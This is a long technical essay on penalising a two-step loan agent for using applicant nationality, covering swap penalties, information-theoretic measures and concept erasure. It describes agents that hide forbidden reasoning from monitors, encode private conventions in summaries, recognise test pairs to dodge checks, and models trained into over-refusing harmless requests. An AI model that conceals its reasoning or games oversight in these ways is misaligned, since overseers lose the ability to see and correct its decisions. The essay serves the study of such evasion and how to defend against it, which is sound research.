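American discrimination law draws a related distinction. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, whether based directly on a protected characteristic or on a proxy chosen for that purpose. Disparate impact is the unjustified adverse effect of a neutral practice on a protected group. A ban on use is closer to a rule against disparate treatment, and an outcome penalty is closer to a rule against disparate impact, though Lipton and colleagues caution that meeting the technical criterion may not satisfy the legal one. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate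 impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports that the bureau was concerned, among other things, that liability for impact might require lenders to balance decisions by race, much as the agent in the 60/40 example balances them by nationality. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* notes that disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act, which covers loans secured by homes, and that state laws are unchanged. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations sued over the new rule in October.

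### When an outcome penalty is the right choice

An outcome penalty suits a designer who objects to the unequal outcome itself and accepts that the agent may use nationality to correct it. It is then usually better to let the agent use nationality openly than to leave it to find substitutes like hair length, because a separate threshold for each group loses less accuracy and keeps the strongest applicants in each group ahead of the weaker ones.

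If the aim is to stop the use of nationality, the penalty is suitable only where an agent that ignored nationality would show little or no gap on the chosen measure. A designer can check this beforehand by training a model on the permitted information alone and measuring its gap. The designer also needs enough decisions in each group to measure the gap reliably, outcomes that arrive during training, and a measure that covers every decision through which the agent could treat people differently. Where the permitted information is correlated with nationality, as income is in the 60/40 example, a penalty large enough to change the agent's behaviour will push it to use nationality.

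## Penalising decisions that change when the forbidden information changes

Farquhar and colleagues exposed hidden use after training by changing the nationality on each application. A designer can make the same comparison part of the reward:

1. Run the whole system on an application and estimate the probability that it accepts.
2. Change the applicant's nationality and nothing else.
3. Run the whole system again, starting with the sender.
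4. Subtract from the reward a weight *w* times the distance between the two decision distributions.

For an accept-or-reject decision, the distance is the absolute difference between the two acceptance probabilities. If the agent accepts an applicant 90% of the time when they are listed as Welsh and 40% when they are listed as English, the distance is 0.5. The distance is 0 for an agent that abstains from using nationality and 1 for an agent that decides on nationality alone.

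The penalty applies to hidden use because it depends only on the decision. If the decision changes with the nationality, the agent loses reward, even if nobody can tell how the information reached the receiver. The second run, with the nationality changed, has to start with the sender, because a receiver that reads the same summary again will make the same decision.

Unlike a detection penalty, it also spares an agent that mentions nationality but decides on cash flow alone.

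### The loan example with a swap penalty

In the earlier payoff formulas, an exact swap penalty acts like a monitor that catches all use, open or hidden, and never raises a false alarm. As before, using nationality gains 0.30 matched answers per application, and hiding the use loses 0.05.

| Behaviour | Distance | Average reward | w = 0.1 | w = 0.28 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open use | 1 | 0.30 − w | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.20 |
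| Hidden use | 1 | 0.25 − w | 0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Abstention beats hidden use once *w* exceeds G − c, or 0.25. The detection penalty had to exceed 25 because the monitor's alarm rate differed by only 0.01 between hidden use and abstention, whereas the quantity penalised here differs by 1.

Open use now earns more than hidden use at every weight, since hiding loses accuracy without avoiding any penalty. For abstaining to beat open use as well, the weight has to exceed 0.30. If the designer keeps the original detection penalty of 0.5 alongside the swap penalty, a weight of just over 0.245 is enough, because the monitor already deters open use.

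The designer can choose a weight without knowing G or c. With two nationalities, an agent might accept one and reject the other among applicants whose forms are otherwise identical. If it instead gave all these applicants the decision it now gives the larger group, it would lose at most one matched answer for each member of the smaller group, which contains at most half of them. Using nationality therefore can't gain the agent more than 0.5 matched answers per application, so any weight above 0.5 is enough. In the loan task, the smaller group makes up 30% of the applicants with a given cash-flow result, so the gain is 0.30.

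A large penalty weight also does less damage here than under the other penalties. An agent that accepts everyone and an agent that abstains from using the forbidden information both have a swap distance of zero, but the abstaining agent matches 20 more answers in every 100, so it scores higher. Under the penalty on group gaps, accepting everyone could score higher than abstaining.

The contrast between 0.25 and 25 depends on three assumptions. The designer must be able to measure the distance exactly, and the system must behave in the comparison as it does when making real decisions. Changing the word "Welsh" must also change everything in the application that reveals nationality. This last assumption holds in the loan task, where the other facts reveal nothing about nationality except through their link to the recorded answers, but it holds for few real applications.

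The comparison doesn't depend on the agent using nationality every time. If it uses nationality in half of its decisions, it gains half as much and has a distance of 0.5, so the threshold stays the same.

### Measuring the distance

If the sender's summary varies between runs, the decision may vary too, so the designer has to estimate the acceptance probabilities from repeated runs. With only one run of each version, chance differences look like use of the forbidden information. An abstaining agent that accepts a borderline applicant 70% of the time will disagree with itself in 42% of comparisons. At a weight of 0.5, it loses an average of 0.21 on each such applicant without having used nationality. It can avoid this loss by deciding more predictably, but training needs some variation to find better behaviour.

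One correction is to run each version twice and pair each Welsh run with an English run. With an acceptance counted as 1 and a rejection as 0, each pair's difference is the Welsh result minus the English result. The product of the two differences averages to the square of the true gap in acceptance rates, which is zero for an agent that abstains.

However, squaring makes the penalty for occasional use very small. If the agent uses nationality in a random share *s* of its decisions, it gains 0.30*s* and loses *ws*². It does best at *s* = 0.15/*w*, or 30% of decisions when *w* = 0.5 and 5% when *w* = 3. Raising *w* makes use rarer but never makes complete abstention the best behaviour.

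The simplest comparison needs two runs for every one in ordinary training, and the corrected comparison needs four. A designer can avoid most of the extra runs by comparing only a random tenth of the applications and multiplying the penalty's weight by ten, which keeps the average penalty the same but makes it noisier. This follows Becker's advice to check rarely and fine heavily, and it works here if the designer picks the applications after the agent has decided, so that the agent can't influence or anticipate which ones are checked.

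### What else changes with nationality

Changing one word measures only the direct effect of nationality on the decision. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a broader test. A predictor is *counterfactually fair* if its predictions for each person would have the same distribution had that person belonged to a different group. For someone with observed features *x* and group *a*, any other group *a′* and every prediction *y*, this means

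P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a),

where Ŷ(a′) is the prediction after setting the group to *a′*.

Calculating the right-hand side requires a causal model of what influences what. The designer infers the person's background characteristics from the observed facts, sets the group to *a′*, and then recalculates everything that the group influences, including the other features. Only facts that the group doesn't influence stay fixed, so a predictor that uses only those facts always passes.

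The two tests can give opposite results. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges that group. Changing the race on the form leaves the car red, so the insurer passes the one-word swap, but it fails counterfactual fairness because the driver might have bought a different car had they been of another race. A second insurer uses race to subtract the group's taste for red and estimate aggressiveness, so it is counterfactually fair but fails the one-word swap.

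The first insurer abstains from using race, while the second uses race to correct for colour. A designer has to decide which practice the rule is meant to forbid before choosing what to swap.

An example involving language shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a lender accepts each applicant with a probability of 40%, plus 20 percentage points if the form says "Welsh", 10 if the applicant's first language is Welsh and 30 if income exceeds expenses. One Welsh applicant speaks Welsh and has a job that requires it, which keeps her income above her expenses. Had she been English, she would have had neither the language nor the job, and her expenses would have exceeded her income.

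| What the designer changes | Probability of acceptance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | |
| Nationality only | 80% | 0.20 |
| Nationality and language, with income unchanged | 70% | 0.30 |
| Nationality, language and income | 40% | 0.60 |

The distance of 0.20 is the direct effect of nationality, and 0.60 is its total effect. The distance of 0.30 is a *path-specific effect*, which counts the influence of nationality along only some routes. This measure suits a lender who regards language as a stand-in for nationality but income as fair evidence that an applicant can repay.

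Penalising the total effect can rule out a lot of useful evidence. Kusner and colleagues consider a world in which prejudiced employers turn away qualified members of one group, who then default on loans more often. Group membership is then a cause of default, so even a perfect forecast of who will default is counterfactually unfair. A lender would have to rely on facts the prejudice doesn't affect, such as qualifications.

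Birthplace raises a different problem because it is usually a cause of nationality. A causal model keeps birthplace fixed when nationality changes, so an agent that rejects everyone born in England could pass the test for nationality. Kusner and colleagues discuss the same problem with race and a mother's race. They argue that the list of protected attributes is at fault and should include the causes of every attribute already on it.

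### When the reward gives an agent a reason to respond

The same causal diagrams can help a designer predict, before training an agent, what it will respond to. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows show what influences what and the agent's decision and reward have their own kinds of node. A reward creates a *response incentive* on a variable if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would change the decision in at least some situations.

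To check for a response incentive, the designer first deletes the arrow to the decision from any observation that adds no information about the reward beyond the agent's other observations. If no chain of arrows still leads from the variable to the decision, there can be no such incentive.

In the main example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school an applicant attended, and the school influences the grades, but gender influences neither. The first step deletes the arrow from gender to the prediction, but a chain still runs from race through the school to the prediction. The accuracy reward can therefore make every optimal predictor respond to race, even though race isn't one of its inputs. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when all optimal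 policies are counterfactually unfair.

Removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive. It also makes race newly useful to the predictor, which can no longer infer from the school what race would suggest about grades. If another input correlates with race, the predictor will have an incentive to use that input.

In the loan task, the accuracy reward creates a response incentive on nationality. A detection penalty of 0.5 leaves that incentive in place, because the best policy is then to use nationality and hide it. A swap penalty with a weight above 0.30 removes the incentive. The diagram alone doesn't give these thresholds, because it shows which incentives are possible but not how strong they are.

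A swap penalty also doesn't cover what an agent can gain by changing its environment. Suppose a loan agent also writes the lender's advertisements and earns more when fewer English people apply. It could word the advertisements to discourage them, and swapping the nationality on the applications that do arrive would not reveal this.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) addresses that kind of problem. The designer marks a part of the world that the agent should not use as a means to reward. Training then calculates the agent's reward as if that part had developed the way it would under some default behaviour. For the lender, this would mean rewarding the agent as if the mix of applicants had stayed the same.

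Their simplest example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and an ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. If the training calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. The agent still adapts to events, so if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short way.

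The researchers also tested the method on a simulated content recommender, where users' preferences were off limits. Preferences drifted more slowly, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. The method removes the agent's reason to change preferences, but they still drifted because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Some drift occurred even with random recommendations.

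Path-specific effects can also be impossible to measure. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt cite a proof that experiments can't identify such an effect when the same variable feeds both a route that counts and one that doesn't. The Welsh applicant's language is such a variable, because it affects the decision both directly and through her job and income. A lender who wants to penalise the distance of 0.30 must therefore assume a causal model that experiments on applicants can't fully confirm.

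### Training language models to ignore a cue

Researchers have trained language models to give the same answer with and without a cue, mostly to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. In this *consistency training*, the cue takes the place of the forbidden information. Unlike in the loan task, the cue usually points to a wrong or random answer, and nothing in the training rewards the model for following it. These experiments therefore show whether a model can learn to ignore a cue, but not what happens when ignoring it means 30 fewer matched answers in 100.

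The method began with Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo multiple-choice questions and saved its reasoning and answers. They added a user's suggestion to each question and trained the model to produce the response it had given without one. The suggested option was chosen at random, so the model couldn't succeed by learning to reject whatever the user proposed. The training needs no correct answers because the model's own responses are the targets.

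Before training, suggesting a wrong answer made the model choose it 23 percentage points more often. After training, the effect was 3 points, compared with 16 for a control model trained on its own responses to plain questions. Across eight kinds of cue not used in training, the average effect fell from 43 to 27 points, compared with 38 for the control. The effect of one of these cues, the order of two texts, hardly changed. When the model judged which text was better, swapping them reversed its choice about half the time, both before and after training. The researchers suggest that order is harder to ignore because it isn't a piece of text in the prompt.

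*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) repeated the method on newer models at Google DeepMind. Training raised the share of questions on which Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion from 68% to 80%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. A second method, which matched the model's internal activations on the two prompts, did about as well.

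The researchers also applied the training to jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's refusals. On one benchmark, the share of jailbreaks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 68% to 3%. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, with the share falling from 98% to 73% on one test. Part of that loss came from how the researchers chose among their training runs, but the result still suggests that a model can learn to ignore more than the designer intended. A loan agent might similarly start to disregard legitimate facts that tend to appear alongside nationality.

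Both methods also assume that the model behaves well when the cue is absent. Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak examples where the model had refused the plain request. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns that this kind of training can make existing faults worse. An agent that rejected every applicant would avoid a swap penalty because it treated them all equally, so training must also reward good decisions.

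### Matching decisions and leaving the text free

Training a model to reproduce the whole response to the plain question has the same problem as detection penalties. That response never mentions the cue, so the training also discourages the model from mentioning it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that models learned to stop mentioning a cue in cases where it still swayed their answers.

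Their alternative compares only how often the model gives the answer that the cue suggests. Suppose that it does so in 40% of its responses when the cue is present and in 5% when the cue is absent. The reward for each response to the cued question is

−(0.40 − 0.05) × (T − 0.40),

where T is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. The first kind of response therefore earns −0.21 and the second earns +0.14. Both rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge. What the model writes on the way to its answer doesn't affect the reward, so it loses nothing by saying that the cue influenced it.

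The researchers compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B. They trained on one cue, an argument for a wrong option, and tested on that cue and five others. Matching whole responses worked better than rate matching on the trained cue. On the other five, the methods did equally well with Llama. With GPT OSS, only rate matching did better than the untrained model.

The two kinds of training differed more in their effect on what the models disclosed. Among answers that the cue still swayed, models trained to match whole responses mentioned the cue much less often than before. Models trained on rates mostly did not mention it less, though GPT OSS did for the trained cue. This is a good reason for designers to measure the swap distance on the decision and leave the summary out of the comparison, since a monitor then has a better chance of seeing any use that survives the training.

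Rate matching needed only 64 questions, but the researchers sampled 128 responses to each version of each question, about 16,000 responses in all. The other method needed at least 2,000 questions to have a significant effect.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the loan task. A team at Meta built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention, and labelled each pair for whether that difference should affect a correct answer. They penalised unequal treatment only in pairs where the difference should not matter. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the models' answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups. The team reports that its methods narrowed those differences without lowering overall quality.

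Their models write open-ended answers, so there is no acceptance probability to compare. They compared scores from a reward model instead, and found that the reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. Their most careful method therefore scores both answers under the same prompt. To compare answers to a woman and to a man, it rewrites the man's answer to refer to a woman and scores both under the woman's prompt. It then rewrites the woman's answer to refer to a man and scores both under the man's prompt.

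But equal scores don't guarantee equal treatment. A model could advise women to save and men to invest, and still receive the same average score for both groups. A lender has an easier task because it can compare the decisions directly.

An improvement in robustness can also hide a failure to abstain. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B to resist misleading cues. It reports that a correct endorsement from an expert raised the model's accuracy by about 7 percentage points before training and by about 13 afterwards. This change is welcome if the aim is to stop a model from following bad advice. But if the designer had forbidden any use of endorsements, it would mean that the model's answers had come to depend on them more.

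### Where the comparison fails

A swap penalty covers only the information the designer changes. Suppose birthplace agrees with nationality in 95% of applications, and the designer changes nationality but not birthplace. An agent that uses birthplace to decide matches 95% of the recorded answers and keeps 0.25 of the 0.30 gain. Its swap distance is zero, so no penalty weight makes abstention the better choice. Hidden use escapes a monitor that can't recognise it in the same way, but here the gap is in the designer's list of things to change.

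Birthplace has the same role here as hair length had in the hiring simulation. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that in reinforcement learning the reward, like the other inputs, often carries information about the attribute.

Changing some of the substitutes as well can produce a contradictory application. If the form now says "English" but still lists a Welsh-language school and a degree in Welsh literature, an agent might reject it because it looks fraudulent, and the penalty would count that rejection as use of nationality. Rewriting the school and the degree avoids the contradiction but may also change how qualified the applicant seems. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone applying counterfactual fairness must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how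 to judge their closeness to the real world. Two reasonable designers could choose differently and penalise different agents.

Traces of the original can also help an agent escape the penalty. If a form lists the applicant's nationality as "English" and birthplace as Cardiff, the agent may infer that the designer has edited the form and that the applicant is really Welsh. It can then accept both versions, so the distance is zero even though the decision still depends on the true nationality.

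Test pairs kept separate from the ordinary training applications are easier still to evade, because the agent can abstain on any pair it recognises and use nationality everywhere else. If it recognises 99 pairs in 100, the average distance on the pairs falls to 0.01, and the penalty weight needed to deter hidden use rises from 0.25 to 25. Comparing each application that earns reward with its own edited copy is safer, because an agent that abstained on the original would lose the extra reward it could get there by using nationality.

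Some forbidden information isn't in the input. A model may have learned in earlier training that a named applicant once defaulted, so there is nothing in the application to edit. Changing the name keeps the model from drawing on that memory but also changes who is applying. Comparing the model with one that never saw the fact would show whether the fact affects the decision, but this requires a second round of training. Rate matching doesn't need a clean version of the prompt, which helps when a cue is spread through a text, but it still needs versions in which the cue differs.

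Courts face the same difficulty with information in people's heads. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that the government can force a witness to give self-incriminating testimony if prosecutors then use neither the testimony nor anything derived from it against that witness. Derived evidence includes whatever investigators find by following leads from the testimony. Nobody can rerun an investigation without the testimony, so the Court required the prosecution to prove that its evidence came from an independent source. In insider trading cases, some appeals courts had asked whether the trader used inside information, which left a defence for someone who would have made the same trade anyway. Under Rule 10b5-1, which the SEC adopted in 2000, a trade instead generally counts as based on inside information if the trader was aware of that information when trading.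 The main exception covers trades made under a contract, instruction or written plan that the trader adopted before learning the information, when the decision could not have depended on it.

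## Penalising information that reaches the receiver

In the two-step loan task, a designer can borrow the approach of Rule 10b5-1, which is based on what a trader knew, and penalise the summary for the information it gives the receiver about nationality. A receiver that never learns the nationality can't act on it, and the penalty applies whether or not a monitor detects anything in the text. But as with a detection penalty, the sender also loses reward for passing on a fact that the receiver then ignores.

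### Noninterference

The strictest version of this rule is *noninterference*, a computer security concept that Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models*. According to SRI, where the theory was developed, one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing it does can affect what is later visible to the other. On a shared computer, for example, users without security clearance should see the same output whatever the cleared users do with secret files.

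In the loan task, nationality is the secret and the summary is the output. A sender that writes with some randomness meets the standard if every possible summary is equally likely whether an otherwise identical form says "Welsh" or "English". The receiver sees only the summary, so its decision can't depend on that word either, however well it has learned to read the sender's style.

Noninterference either holds or fails, so it gives no way to set the penalty for a summary that varies only slightly with nationality. If the designer changes only the word for nationality, noninterference, like the swap penalty, fails to detect a sender that passes on the applicant's birthplace.

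### Measuring the information in bits

*Mutual information* measures how much one thing reveals about another, as the reduction in an observer's uncertainty. For a fact with two possible values, one of which has probability *p*, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose half the applicants are Welsh and half are English, and 90% of the Welsh applicants are accepted while 90% of the English ones are rejected. Before seeing the decision, an observer has H(0.5) = 1 bit of uncertainty about an applicant's nationality. Afterwards the observer is 90% sure, which leaves H(0.9) = 0.47 bits. The decision and nationality therefore share about 0.53 bits of information. If both rates were 70%, they would share only 0.12 bits.

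An agent that decides on cash flow alone reaches that 70% without using nationality, so the designer should count only what the summary reveals beyond the permitted facts. With N for nationality, M for the message and P for the permitted facts, this is the conditional mutual information

I(N; M | P) = H(N | P) − H(N | P, M).

In the next table, cash flow is the only permitted fact, and birthplace matches nationality in an assumed 95% of applications. The last column gives the swap distance when the designer changes only nationality and the receiver uses everything it learns.

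| What the summary reveals | Bits about nationality | Bits beyond cash flow | Swap distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Cash flow and birthplace | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Cash flow and nationality | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1 |

As the birthplace row shows, the main advantage over a swap penalty is that the designer doesn't have to think of every substitute for nationality. Anything outside the permitted list counts towards the penalty if it reveals nationality. The designer still has to choose the permitted list carefully, because if it includes birthplace, the sender can pass on most of the same information without penalty.

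Conditional information also distinguishes two agents that would receive the same penalty on group gaps. One agent accepts a random 70% of Welsh applicants and 30% of English ones, and its decisions carry 0.10 bits of information about nationality beyond what cash flow provides. The other agent decides on cash flow alone, so its decisions carry no additional information about nationality.

Penalising all information about nationality, including what cash flow reveals, would give the sender a reason to obscure the applicant's income. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) found a similar waste in medical images. The researchers removed traces of chest tubes from one model's numerical representations of images, which another model then used to identify pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. When tubes and collapsed lungs were strongly associated, the removal made tubes easier to detect among patients with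 the same diagnosis. A version with a different target leaked about as much information about tubes within each diagnosis but lost 76% less performance on one measure of the diagnostic task. The original method's extra loss achieved nothing except blocking an inference that the designers were willing to permit.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the agent's reward is its accuracy minus β for each bit of information the receiver gets beyond cash flow. Revealing nationality outright raises accuracy by 0.30 and incurs a penalty of 0.88β, so abstaining earns more reward once β exceeds 0.34.

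The sender can also be vague. If the summary leaves the receiver only 80% sure of the nationality, accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, and the summary reveals H(0.7) − H(0.8), or 0.16 bits. At β = 0.5, this vague summary earns 0.02 more than abstention, while full disclosure earns 0.14 less than abstention. The first small improvements in accuracy reveal the least information per matched answer, so deterring them takes the highest β, about 0.82. When β is between 0.34 and 0.82, the penalty reduces the use of nationality without eliminating it.

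These thresholds assume that the designer can measure the information exactly and that vagueness has no cost of its own.

### Why the designer needs a decoder

A decision has only two possible values, so a designer can measure the information in decisions by counting how often each value goes with each nationality. Counting doesn't work for summaries, because hardly any two will be identical, even among thousands.

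The usual substitute is a *decoder*, a model that reads the summary and estimates the probability that the applicant is Welsh. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes how to account for what is already known. One decoder receives the baseline information and the text's representation, another receives the baseline and a blank, and the difference in their performance measures what the text adds. For the lender, the baseline would be the applicant's income, expenses and other permitted facts.

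A decoder can miss information that is in the summary. If it detects only the names of nations, the sender incurs no penalty for conveying nationality through tone. The designer has then built another detection penalty, with the decoder as the monitor. If the decoder detects a tenth of the information, the effective penalty is a tenth as large, and if it detects none, no value of β helps.

Early attempts to fix this by continually retraining the decoder as the sender changes had discouraging results. Researchers made these attempts on text classifiers, well before they applied the method to language-model agents.

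### Text that fooled the adversary it was trained against

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used a network, the encoder, to turn each Twitter post into a list of numbers. One classifier used those numbers to predict whether the post was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same numbers. The researchers trained the encoder to help the first classifier and make the adversary fail.

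The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy, with and without adversarial training of the encoder.

| Attribute and task | No adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Race, sentiment task | 64.5% | 56.0% |
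| Race, mention task | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender, mention task | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age, mention task | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The training removed more than half of the above-chance accuracy in the first row but less than a quarter of it for gender and age. On posts the encoder had never seen, the new classifier recovered race more often, 59.7% of the time instead of 56.0%.

Serious leaks are possible even with an average of 56%. A decoder would get that score if 12 summaries in 100 gave nationality away completely and the rest revealed nothing.

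Stronger adversaries helped only in some cases. With five adversaries, the new classifier's accuracy at predicting race in the sentiment task fell from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the encoder could not learn the task. When the researchers changed the data so that race was associated with sentiment, larger adversaries made the leak worse. This version is closer to the loan task, where nationality predicts the recorded answer, so keeping it helps the sender. In the balanced data, the encoder had retained race even though it did not help with the task.

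Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the adversary's score during training can't be trusted and should be checked with a separately trained classifier. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) supports this. It argues that, since the information was still there, earlier adversaries failed mainly because they were hard to train.

Newer methods do better. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports settings in which classifiers trying to recover the removed attribute did about as well as guessing. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested its method with several types of decoder on the Twitter data that Elazar and Goldberg had used for race. On the mention task, where always guessing the more common group would score 50.1%, a four-layer network scored 52.9%, and a much simpler decoder, which looks up the most similar known examples,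 scored 57.3%. A designer who relied on the network alone would have missed more than half of the leak that the simpler decoder found.

These studies erase information from lists of numbers, which is a more controlled problem than training a sender to write neutral prose. But they show that a low score from one decoder is weak evidence that the information is gone, especially if the sender was trained against that decoder.

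### Using the agent's own probabilities

A designer can sometimes calculate the information without a decoder. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, made it part of an agent's reward. Their agent knew which of two corners of a small grid held a reward, and an observer had to infer the corner from the agent's movements.

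At each step, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities and the average of those probabilities over both goals. This shows how much the agent's behaviour depends on its goal. Averaged over many steps, it gives the mutual information between goal and action, given the agent's position. The researchers multiplied this quantity by a weight and added it to the reward. The agent learned to reveal its goal when the weight was positive and to conceal it when the weight was negative.

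With a negative weight, the agent moved straight up the grid as long as it could before turning towards the correct corner. The researchers then trained an observer to reach the same corner. This observer took about 30% longer than one watching an agent trained to reveal its goal. In another game, the agent could collect a key to the correct door or take a longer route to a master key that opened both. It took the longer route about half the time, so the penalty was strong enough to make it give up some reward to reveal less.

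The agent trained alone, without a model of the observer, so it could not learn to exploit a particular observer's weaknesses. Strouse and colleagues point out that mutual information is an upper bound on what an observer can learn. Even a perfect observer can only guess when it is zero, but a limited observer may learn nothing even when it is positive. The penalty can therefore apply to differences that never affect a decision.

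The same approach could work when the sender is a language model, because the designer can calculate the model's probability of writing a given summary. Suppose a summary is three times as probable when the word on the form is "Welsh" as when it is "English", and both nationalities are equally common. For a Welsh applicant, that summary contributes log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, to the information. The average of these contributions over many summaries for both nationalities is the mutual information between the summary and the word on the form. No decoder can extract more than this, because the calculation uses the same probabilities that produced the summaries.

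The calculation covers only the facts that the designer changes, so it would miss birthplace unless the designer changed that too. It also becomes impractical if the sender reasons privately before writing, because the probability of a summary then depends on every line of reasoning that could have led to it. In these cases the designer has to use decoders again.

### Usable information and the steganographic gap

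Mutual information doesn't depend on the reader's abilities. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which contain a great deal of information about an opponent's plans, even though a reader without the key can't extract it. The paper therefore proposes measuring information relative to a particular set of readers.

Anwar and colleagues built their test for steganography on this idea. They compare the receiver with a *Sentinel*, a trusted model of similar ability that has not learned any private code. Both models answer the same question, with and without the message, and the designer scores the answers. The measure can be accuracy or anything else the designer cares about. For each model,

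benefit = best score with the message − best score without it.

The *steganographic gap* is the receiver's benefit minus the Sentinel's. Dividing the gap by the receiver's benefit gives a normalised gap, with a maximum of 1. For example, if a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the Sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points and the normalised gap is 0.75. A positive gap means the message contains something useful that the Sentinel can't extract.

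The test requires three things. The designer must be able to intercept the message and replay it to both models, the designer must be able to score their responses without real-world consequences, and the message must have its effect within the period the test covers. Loan summaries meet the first two requirements because a lender can store them and collect decisions without paying out money. They would fail the third if a phrase in the summary mattered only when the borrower applied again a year later.

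Both models also need all the information that the receiver will have in actual use. Anwar and colleagues prove that a message can have no measured gap if it helps only when combined with a fact missing from the test. They also prove that, for any finite list of test questions, some hidden message will go undetected. But that message must be useless for every question on the list, so the result is less worrying for a lender who already tests the loan decision.

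### How well the gap tracks hidden information

To check the measure, the researchers gave the receiver its own written reasoning and gave the Sentinel a copy with a varying share of the words scrambled. The questions covered mathematics, science and coin tracking. When the Sentinel had the same ability as the receiver, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words scrambled to 1 with all of them scrambled.

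The result depended on the question the models had to answer. When the researchers scrambled the words but left the numerals alone, the gap for solving the mathematical problems stayed near zero, because the numerals were enough to work out the answer. But when the models had to say whether the text contained a remark about being evaluated, the gap on the same kind of text rose sharply with the amount of scrambling.

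The gap also matched expectations when measured between trained models. On the coin task, it was close to zero when a model served as its own Sentinel and reached 0.92 when the receiver, but not the Sentinel, had trained on a substitute vocabulary. Giving the Sentinel more time to reason reduced the gap.

The choice of Sentinel can produce misleading results, though. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write encoded reasoning. After 6,000 training examples, the normalised gap was 0.20 with the original GPT-4.1 as Sentinel and 1.00 with GPT-5. GPT-5 had often returned an empty answer when given encoded text, and a designer could easily have mistaken these refusals for perfect concealment.

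Anwar and colleagues also planted six private conventions in summaries from a version of the loan task. The receiver decided every case correctly, while the Sentinel's accuracy ranged from 48% to 74%, leaving gaps of 27 to 52 percentage points. Part of the largest gap came from a writing style unfamiliar to the Sentinel. When the Sentinel first rewrote those summaries in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%.

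The gap can also serve as a training signal. The researchers rewarded a paraphrasing model for reducing the gap on the coin task and penalised it when the receiver's answers got worse. The model learned to rewrite the reasoning so that the Sentinel could use it almost as well as the receiver, which nearly eliminated the gap. A paraphraser trained without the gap in its reward did not achieve this.

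That success also shows what a gap penalty encourages. It rewards messages that everyone can understand equally well, including messages that convey forbidden information.

### The loan summaries that passed both tests

Anwar and colleagues ran the test twice on the loan model they had rewarded for varying the tone of its summaries, asking first for the applicant's nationality and then for the recorded decision. The trained model was the receiver and the original model was the Sentinel. Both models also saw the application with the nationality removed.

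| Question | Receiver's accuracy | Sentinel's accuracy | Receiver's benefit | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 44% | 46% | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded decision | 88% | 88% | 11 points | −1.00 |

Neither model named the nationality better than chance, and the gap was never positive. A penalty on the gap, or on these decoders' success at naming the nationality, would therefore have deducted nothing. Yet 88% is far above the 70% achievable from the permitted facts.

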